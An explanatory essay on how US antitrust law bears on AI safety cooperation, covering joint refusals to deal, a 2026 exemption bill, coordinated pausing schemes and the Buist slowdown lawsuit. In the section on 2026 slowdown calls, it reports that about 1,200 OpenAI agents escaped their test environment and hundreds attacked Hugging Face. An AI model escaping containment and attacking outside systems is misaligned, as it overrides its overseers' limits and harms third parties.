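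The six would have a plausible case for such an agreement if the faulty software ran power stations, but a weak one if it ran a furniture factory. With the government's approval, all six could refuse to deal with the company and keep the full $72 million deterrent. But they couldn't start the process themselves, and a company planning to hide an accident would have little reason to expect officials to organize a boycott.

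### Asking for a law, and obeying one

Companies can ask the government to act against the target without breaking antitrust law. This protection is called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In the first, decided in 1961, the Court ruled for railroads that had campaigned for laws to hurt the trucking industry. The doctrine does not protect sham campaigns, such as a series of baseless complaints meant to tie up a rival in proceedings.

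The six could therefore write jointly to the regulator, hand over their evidence and propose a ban on serving companies that hide accidents. But if they jointly stopped serving the target while they waited for an answer, they could not defend the boycott as part of the request, because that argument failed for the trial lawyers in Washington.

If a valid law requires every cloud company to refuse the target, each can obey without making an agreement with the others. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to rent control in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986). The city's landlords all had to keep their rents below a limit, but they had not conspired to do so. American sanctions work similarly, since every bank must refuse the people on the government's list.

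Such a law keeps all of the deterrence and may add to it, because it also binds the outsiders that hold the remaining 10% of the market. But the six would lose control of the rule and might have to wait years for it.

The government also has to make the decisions. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied antitrust immunity to North Carolina's dental board, which had ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. Most of the board's members were practicing dentists, and the state was not supervising them. A state law that let the six cloud companies choose whom to cut off could fail to give them immunity for the same reason.

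### What the 2026 bill would allow

A bill in Congress would exempt some agreements about dangerous AI from antitrust law. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on July 23, 2026. Members of both parties introduced the U.S. House bill of the same name (2026) that day, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow AI exemption in the annual defense bill at one stage of its negotiation. The July bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends in early January 2027.

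The exemption's information clause lets companies exchange information and assistance about certain AI risks, including theft by hostile countries, help with making weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human control. Its delay clause lets companies agree to reduce such a risk by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, use, development or training of AI. They must first give the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction.

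The information clause does not protect a refusal to deal, because a later provision specifies that the clause does not permit boycotts, price fixing or dividing up markets. If the factory software used AI and posed one of the listed risks, the six could share their evidence under the clause but could not agree to stop dealing with the target.

The delay clause could arguably cover a boycott. A cloud company that withdraws its computers limits the target's use and training of AI, and the clause does not require the restricted AI to belong to one of the companies making the agreement. The ban on boycotts also applies only to the information clause, so a lawyer for the six could argue that Congress deliberately left it out of the delay clause.

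The target would have good counterarguments. Courts generally read antitrust exemptions narrowly. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), the sponsors' summary from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, lists boycotts among the conduct that "stays illegal", without distinguishing between the bill's clauses. A Just Security article by people who developed an earlier version of the proposal describes the delay clause as covering coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI. The bill therefore plainly goes beyond information sharing, but firms cannot count on it to protect a refusal to serve someone else. Congress could settle whether it protects such refusals by adding a sentence to the bill.

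Even if the delay clause covered the refusal, the six would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any part of their conduct serving another purpose was insubstantial. The two companies with competing software would find that difficult. The six would also have to show that the accident involved one of the listed risks. An injury at one factory might not qualify, though the concealment of its cause could help their case if it substantially reduced the regulator's ability to oversee the software.

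The government could still ask a court to stop the refusal if it seemed likely to increase AI risks overall, for instance by driving the target to a less careful provider abroad. Because the exemption is only a defense, the six might also have to fight an expensive lawsuit before a court accepted the exemption.

### The case against exemptions

Firms can use an exemption as cover for collusion. The German carmakers, for example, could have described their secret agreement to limit exhaust cleaning as technical cooperation. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, one respondent warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Most experts opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or business review letters. One preferred guidance partly because agencies can withdraw it more easily than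 Congress can repeal a law.

Large companies could also use an exemption to protect themselves from smaller competitors. For example, they could adopt a safety test that costs $20 million, which a company with billions in revenue could easily afford, and then refuse to supply any start-up that had not taken it. When AI companies asked for a waiver in September 2026, Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies shared the concern.

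Other critics consider an exemption unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argues that the law already allows legitimate cooperation on safety. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise argues that AI companies have more room to work together than the debate suggests. This argument is good for shared tests and accident reports, most of which would probably survive the rule of reason, but much weaker for joint refusals, which existing law often forbids.

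Supporters respond to objections by proposing conditions on the exemptions. Felstead suggests amending the joint research law to allow pauses in AI development, but only for narrowly defined dangers and through a process that is transparent, temporary and open to review. The Senate bill puts the burden of proof on the companies and requires them to limit other uses of the information they receive.

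These conditions do more to prevent collusion than to protect small firms, because a company may sincerely believe in a safety test that its smaller competitors can't afford. An exemption for refusals to deal would need further conditions, such as affordable testing and decision-makers who do not compete with the target. In the cloud example, the two companies with competing software would have no say in the decision, and service would resume after a few months unless an independent body found that the danger remained.

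The Senate bill also falls short on transparency because it would keep the companies' notices to the Justice Department secret. Secrecy may be wise when a notice describes a weakness that criminals could exploit. But it also prevents the target from answering the accusation, and other companies from learning from the case how to avoid the same treatment.

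## Refusals to deal among frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, often called labs, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for an antitrust waiver so that rival labs could discuss slowing down together. A pact to cut off a lab that breaks a safety norm would be a different agreement, and its most important members might be suppliers rather than AI developers. Most labs buy their chips and much of their computing power from other companies, which could hurt a lab far more by refusing to sell to it than its competitors could by refusing to deal with it.

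Four American labs matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI makes Grok.

### Who could refuse, and what the target could use instead

| What the lab needs | Who could refuse | Coverage | What the target could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | ASML, TSMC, Nvidia | Nearly all of the most advanced chips | Keep using the chips it has, or rent other people's |
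| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and smaller providers | High for a lab with few data centers of its own | Move to another provider, or build |
| Rivals' models | Other labs | High among the best models | Use its own models |
| App stores | Apple and Google | Nearly all phones outside China | Sell through its website and directly to businesses |
| Insurance | Insurers | High if the large ones agreed | Pay its own losses |
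| Outside evaluation | A few specialist groups | High, because few have the skill | Hire another firm, or go without |

The chip industry has the most leverage in theory, but it mostly supplies labs indirectly. Felstead notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has a near monopoly on advanced chips, and that the Dutch company ASML has a near-total monopoly on a type of machine needed to make them. Labs mostly buy their chips through designers such as Nvidia or rent them from cloud companies. To keep chips from one lab, TSMC would have to threaten to stop supplying the designers and cloud companies that served that lab, a secondary refusal against some of its largest customers. The lab would also keep the chips it already had, so it would fall behind over a year or two instead of stopping at once.

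A cloud company can act faster because it can switch off rented machines the same day. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sell roughly 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure services, but some labs depend on them much more than others. Google trains Gemini on its own chips in its own data centers, and SpaceXAI has built very large data centers too. A pact among cloud companies would therefore threaten OpenAI and Anthropic much more than Google or SpaceXAI, even if all four had broken the same norm.

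OpenAI's history with Microsoft shows how much a lab's access to computing power can depend on its contracts. In *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), ChatGPT subscribers allege that Microsoft used a secret agreement to restrict OpenAI's supply of computing power, and that this kept ChatGPT's prices high, at one point 100 to 200 times those of competitors for the same amount of text. OpenAI later started buying computing power from Google, according to *Antitrust Lawsuit Claims Microsoft Has Artificially Inflated ChatGPT Prices*, a summary of the case. If the subscribers are right, OpenAI could replace little of the missing capacity while the agreement bound it, but much more afterward. A lab that feared a collective refusal to deal could protect itself by signing with several suppliers in advance.

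Labs also sell one another access to their models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken Anthropic's terms of service, but it kept access open for safety testing. Each company also tested the other's public models that year. OpenAI could do without Claude because it had its own models, but a similar refusal would do more harm to a software company that had built its product on someone else's model.

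Removing a chatbot from an app store would cost its maker many casual users, though they could still use its website. Business customers whose software connects directly to the model would be unaffected. Musk's companies considered the stores important enough to sue over. Liedtke (2025) reported in *Elon Musk sues Apple and OpenAI, alleging they are stifling AI competition* that Musk had accused Apple of favoring ChatGPT in its App Store rankings. The suit also challenges ChatGPT's place in the iPhone's own AI features, which OpenAI says is not exclusive. According to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), Apple left the case in September 2026 under a confidential settlement, and OpenAI is scheduled for a jury trial on March 15, 2027.

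Insurers and evaluators have less leverage over AI than over nuclear power. A reactor owner must carry property insurance, but a lab can train models without it. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, can stop a lab only if its customers, its insurers or the law require their approval. They may also depend on the lab for money. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. With that much money at stake, a firm would find it hard to stop working with the lab.

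### Suppliers that own part of the target

Several of these suppliers own shares in the labs they would have to refuse to supply. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic and rent it computing power, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI. A law journal post, *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?*, describes experts' fears that Nvidia's $100 billion partnership with OpenAI will give both companies an unfair advantage.

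A supplier that owns a stake in a lab is less willing to refuse to serve it. Suppose, for illustration, that a cloud company owns 10% of a lab worth $500 billion, and that a refusal would cut the lab's value by a fifth. The cloud company would lose $10 billion on its shares, on top of the lost cloud revenue. Members of a private pact could hardly fine the company that much for continuing to serve the lab.

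Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that the ties between technology platforms and AI developers are most likely an efficient division of labor, in which the platforms specialize in providing money and computing power. If Barnett is right, ending such a partnership would hurt both sides. A platform's threat to cut off a developer would be stronger because the developer would struggle to replace the platform, but the platform would also hesitate to carry out the threat.

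Rivalry has the opposite effect. Google competes directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models, so each could win customers from a lab it cut off and might be too quick to refuse to deal with it. Few people would trust them to judge whether the lab was dangerous. Their rivalry would also make an American court more likely to apply the per se rule. The lab's customers might sue too. ChatGPT subscribers, rather than OpenAI, brought the Microsoft case.

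### Outsiders and models that anyone can copy

Companies outside a boycott can keep its target in business. Smaller cloud companies and foreign data centers could rent it machines. A software company that had lost access to one lab's model could turn to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

A maker of open-weight models is also a very difficult target. Once it publishes a model, thousands of companies can run copies, and the maker can't take them back. To keep a dangerous model out of use, signatories would have to refuse to deal with every company that ran it. They could still make the next model harder to train by withholding chips or computing power, but a Chinese developer may get most of its computing power from Chinese companies that have not joined.

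Those companies have little reason to join a pact that American labs design. Amodei wrote in his essay of widening America's lead over China, and Chinese state media responded with criticism. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes *China Daily*, which called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. A company that thinks a norm exists to hold it back will want to stay out, and it may gain customers by doing so.

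### What it would take to deter a lab

Suppose three cloud companies threaten to stop serving any lab that begins training a new model before an independent evaluator has approved the previous one. All numbers here are assumed. A year of normal business is worth $30 billion to the lab. That figure has to include progress as well as profit, because a lab that spends heavily on research may report little profit but still be badly damaged by losing a year. Skipping the approval is worth $6 billion a year to the lab. The three companies provide 80% of its computing power, and it could replace 40% of that share if they cut it off.

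By the deterrence inequality set out earlier, a six-month refusal would cost the lab 0.8 × 0.6 × 30 × 0.5 = $7.2 billion. The threat deters the lab if this loss exceeds what it expects to gain before being detected, which is $6 billion divided by the yearly chance of detection.

| Assumed case | Chance of detection per year | Expected gain | Cost of refusal | Deters the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
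| All three refuse for six months | 0.25 | $24 billion | $7.2 billion | No |
| The same, with evaluators inside the lab | 0.9 | $6.7 billion | $7.2 billion | Yes, barely |
| The same, but one cloud company keeps serving the lab | 0.9 | $6.7 billion | $3 billion | No |
| All three refuse for two years, without inside evaluators | 0.25 | $24 billion | $28.8 billion | Yes |

The third case assumes that the two companies that cut the lab off had provided 50% of its computing power, and that the lab can replace 60% of that loss, partly by renting more from the company that still supplies it. Even certain detection would not deter the lab in this case, because it would still gain $6 billion. A cloud company that owns part of the lab is the most likely to keep supplying it.

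The two-year refusal is weaker than it looks, because the lab could use that time to find other suppliers or build data centers. If it replaced an average of 55% of its losses instead of 40%, the refusal would cost it $21.6 billion, less than its expected gain.

The inequality also assumes that the gain from a breach stops once the breach is detected. A factory that has to install a fire door loses the money it saved by not having one, but a lab that trained a model too early still has the model and can use it to help develop the next one. A readmission rule for labs might therefore need to cover what happens to the model as well as the lab's future conduct. If the lab could keep using the model throughout the refusal, the penalty might need to be larger than any in the table.

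### Refusals without a pact

Labs already exchange information that could lead several of them to refuse the same customer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead notes that very few details are public. In April 2026, American developers extended this sharing to attempts to copy their models, which typically involve sending a model many questions and training another model on the answers.

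If one lab names the accounts that a copier is using, and the other labs close the copier's accounts too, the copier loses access to all of their models. The legal risk would depend on how the labs did this. Sharing the technical signs of copying and letting each lab decide what to do would resemble the cement makers' credit records, which the Supreme Court allowed. Circulating a list of names so that every lab closed the accounts would be closer to the lumber retailers' list, which the Court condemned. The safety case is also mixed, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards but is also a cheaper competitor.

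The broadest call to stop dealing with a lab came from the American government. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to drop some limits on the military use of Claude. According to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), he declared that no company doing business with the American military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Large cloud and chip companies sell to the military, so his statement could have covered many of Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic called the designation "retaliatory and punitive" and promised to fight it in court.

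Hegseth's declaration resembled a secondary refusal, but it was a government order rather than an agreement among contractors. It also pressured a company for keeping its own safety rules.

Customers who leave a lab one at a time, as some reportedly did in September 2026, have not agreed to act together. The lab may lose as much business as it would in a boycott, but it can't predict how many customers will leave or what would bring them back.

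In 2026, the labs proposed a joint slowdown. Each signatory would restrict its own work, so its customers would get less and all the members would share the loss of progress. In a refusal to deal, the signatories keep working and the target bears most of the loss. Courts ordinarily treat output restrictions, such as a slowdown, as illegal per se, but they might apply a more lenient test to a refusal, depending on who joined and why.

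### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published a detailed plan for a joint slowdown in 2023, under the title *Coordinated pausing*. As Felstead summarizes it, the scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses the development and release of similar models, and publishes no related research.
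3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developers investigate the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step is unusual because it stops companies whose own models may not have failed any test. There is a good reason to stop everyone. A developer that had to stop alone would fall behind its competitors, which would tempt it to test carelessly or hide a bad result. If everyone stops, it loses much less by admitting the failure. But the third step also weakens the incentive to be careful, since a lab that has spent heavily on safety may have to wait for one that hasn't.

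The scheme has four versions. In the first, developers promise nothing and pause only because the public expects them to. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in this version because there is no agreement. It is also the least likely to work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter asking every lab to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

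In the second version, the developers commission an outside evaluator and agree by contract to tell one another when a model fails and to pause. Felstead sees a considerable risk in this version because a court might treat the promise to limit research and supply as illegal per se.

The third version replaces the shared contract with separate ones. Each developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports that its own model or another developer's has failed. Felstead considers this easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion. The developers might then be able to argue for the rule of reason, though one company's failure would still reduce another's output. A court could also infer an agreement from the separate contracts, as in the Texas film case.

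In the fourth version the government requires the pause, which removes the antitrust problem.

Legal risk therefore rises with commitment until the state takes over. According to Felstead, a pause is more likely to hold if the labs commit to it, report to one another, check that the others have stopped and punish anyone who cheats, but each of these features also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

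The five steps include no penalty for a developer that keeps training. A refusal to deal could add one, for example if cloud companies promised to stop serving that developer. The scheme would then contain two restraints, and the labs' lawyers would have to defend both.

OpenAI has made a smaller promise in its Charter, a public statement of principles. If another safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable intellectual work) before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start helping it. Felstead points out that OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but helping would presumably need the other company's consent, which could turn the promise into an agreement. The Charter is also vague about when the promise applies, giving only a "typical" trigger of a better-than-even chance of success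 within two years.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Anthropic became less willing to slow down alone before it called for a collective slowdown. In February 2026 it said it would no longer promise to delay potentially dangerous research on its own when it believed it had no clear lead over its competitors. In June its research institute wrote that the company would expect to slow or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. The institute argued that stopping alone would change which company was ahead without giving anyone time to decide what to do next.

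In July, more than 1,200 people at the leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

The same month, during a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped the closed environment the company had built for them. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law firm Holland & Knight reports that OpenAI then paused part of its training and its work on its next major model. It did so before Amodei published his essay on September 12.

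Amodei proposed three steps. In the first, independent evaluators would work inside each lab with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic said it would do this regardless of what other labs did. In the second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. For instance, a model that could break into software by itself might have to pass certain safety tests before its developer continued, or labs might limit the computing power they used for training. The third step would extend the limits to countries such as China, with inspections.

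None of the three steps involves refusing to deal with a lab that won't take part. Amodei wrote that regulation was the most effective method because it would also cover companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". For the second step, he wanted the government to mediate "or at least enable" the talks by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

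Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the essay that day. Altman also said that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a law "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He and Amodei may have had different work in mind, rather than disagreeing about the law. A lab can let evaluators in without an exemption, but it may well need one to agree with its competitors on how much computing power each will use.

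President Trump rejected the idea and called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, so the companies had neither a waiver nor a law. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out principles for legislation. They include a government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. Such a law would be the fourth version of coordinated pausing.

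### How *Buist v. Anthropic* builds an agreement

On September 18, six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription since September 12, according to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026).

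Plaintiffs in a cartel case usually have to uncover a secret deal. These plaintiffs say the companies' deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses, only press reports and executives' public statements. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, sets out the sequence they rely on:

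- In July, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the statement about competitive pressure, and company representatives began to meet regularly in a working group.
- On the morning of September 12, Amodei called for "industry-wide coordination" and wrote that it would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The plaintiffs treat this as the offer.
- Within about an hour, Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman then agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the first step. Hassabis called the essay the right path. These are the alleged acceptances.
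- On September 14, Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".
- On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been working together for several weeks.

The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows they meant to. The request itself is lawful, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for an exemption. It is also weak evidence of guilt, since a company that wanted to obey the law would ask first too. Going ahead without a waiver would be stronger evidence, but only if the companies did something that required one.

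The plaintiffs' best evidence may be the companies' own explanation of why they had not slowed down separately. Their executives acknowledged the pressure not to slow down alone, which implied that a slowdown made much more sense if their rivals joined. Similar reasoning counted against the Texas film distributors.

The acceptances are less convincing. A chief executive can agree with an essay without promising to do what it recommends. Miller notes that the three rivals endorsed "variations" of the proposal, and none of the quoted statements sets a speed, a limit on computing power or a date. The only definite commitment was to admit evaluators, which does not restrict output. OpenAI also had its own reason to slow down after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The companies can argue that they shared an opinion and then acted separately.

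The working group could therefore matter more than the public posts. It was probably lawful if its members discussed only test results and ways to contain AI agents, but the plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if members compared release dates or training plans. The plaintiffs would need discovery to find out, and they will get it only if the court does not dismiss their complaint. The alleged private contacts involve Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the case against SpaceXAI rests mainly on Musk's endorsement.

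The subscribers must also show a loss, though the prices they pay have not risen. They say that a subscription buys future improvements as well as today's model, so slower improvement at the same price is a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Suppose ten million subscribers each pay $20 a month and the slowdown makes the subscription worth 10% less. Each subscriber loses $2 a month, which comes to $240 million a year in total, or $720 million after trebling. The actual percentage would be very hard to prove, because it depends on which models the labs would have released without the alleged agreement.

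The plaintiffs concede that the agreement has not yet affected the products, since developing a model takes months, but they argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives. They also want an injunction against joint limits on development speed, computing, training, and release dates. Each company could still take its own safety measures.

The plaintiffs argue that antitrust law does not let competitors decide among themselves that "competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not claim that the companies' fears are fake. The Supreme Court gave the engineers the same answer in 1978, and the argument is strong if the plaintiffs can prove that the companies agreed to slow down. Holland & Knight suggests that the companies could avoid this argument by investing jointly in safety research while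 each sets its own timetable.

No court has yet decided whether there was an agreement. The companies' responses were due in mid-October. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take the claims against it to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on October 27 (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on November 16 that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (*SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). As of early October, the first case conference was scheduled for December 23.

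SpaceXAI and OpenAI have to defend themselves against a claim that they agreed to compete less, while Musk's companies prepare to try their own antitrust case against OpenAI in Texas. Their hostility would make such an agreement harder to keep but doesn't rule one out, since bitter rivals have formed cartels before.

### Who should set the pace

Many critics of the slowdown accept that AI is dangerous but distrust the people offering to restrain it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed the slowdown, and was about to go public. If every lab slowed by the same amount, the leader would stay ahead.

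Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and suggest how to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. *The American Conservative* predicts a cartel, because established companies can afford safety requirements that would drive new ones out of business. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders was co-founded by someone who now works at Anthropic.

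The objection about incumbents is stronger against a refusal to deal than against a slowdown. A start-up could try to catch up while the big labs slowed down, but it could not ignore a decision by the main cloud companies to serve only labs that had passed an expensive test. The concern about evaluators also grows if a lab can lose its computing power because of their verdict.

Others object to the rules themselves. In August, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licenses. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

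Four non-profit groups that think the companies have done far too little sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in a California state court on November 12, asking a judge to stop all five from developing or releasing new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the groups rely on the state's unfair competition law and cite AI-assisted cyberattacks. If the groups won, all five companies would have to stop, without needing promises from one another. The subscribers in *Buist* could also win their case, because they object only to limits that the companies set among themselves.
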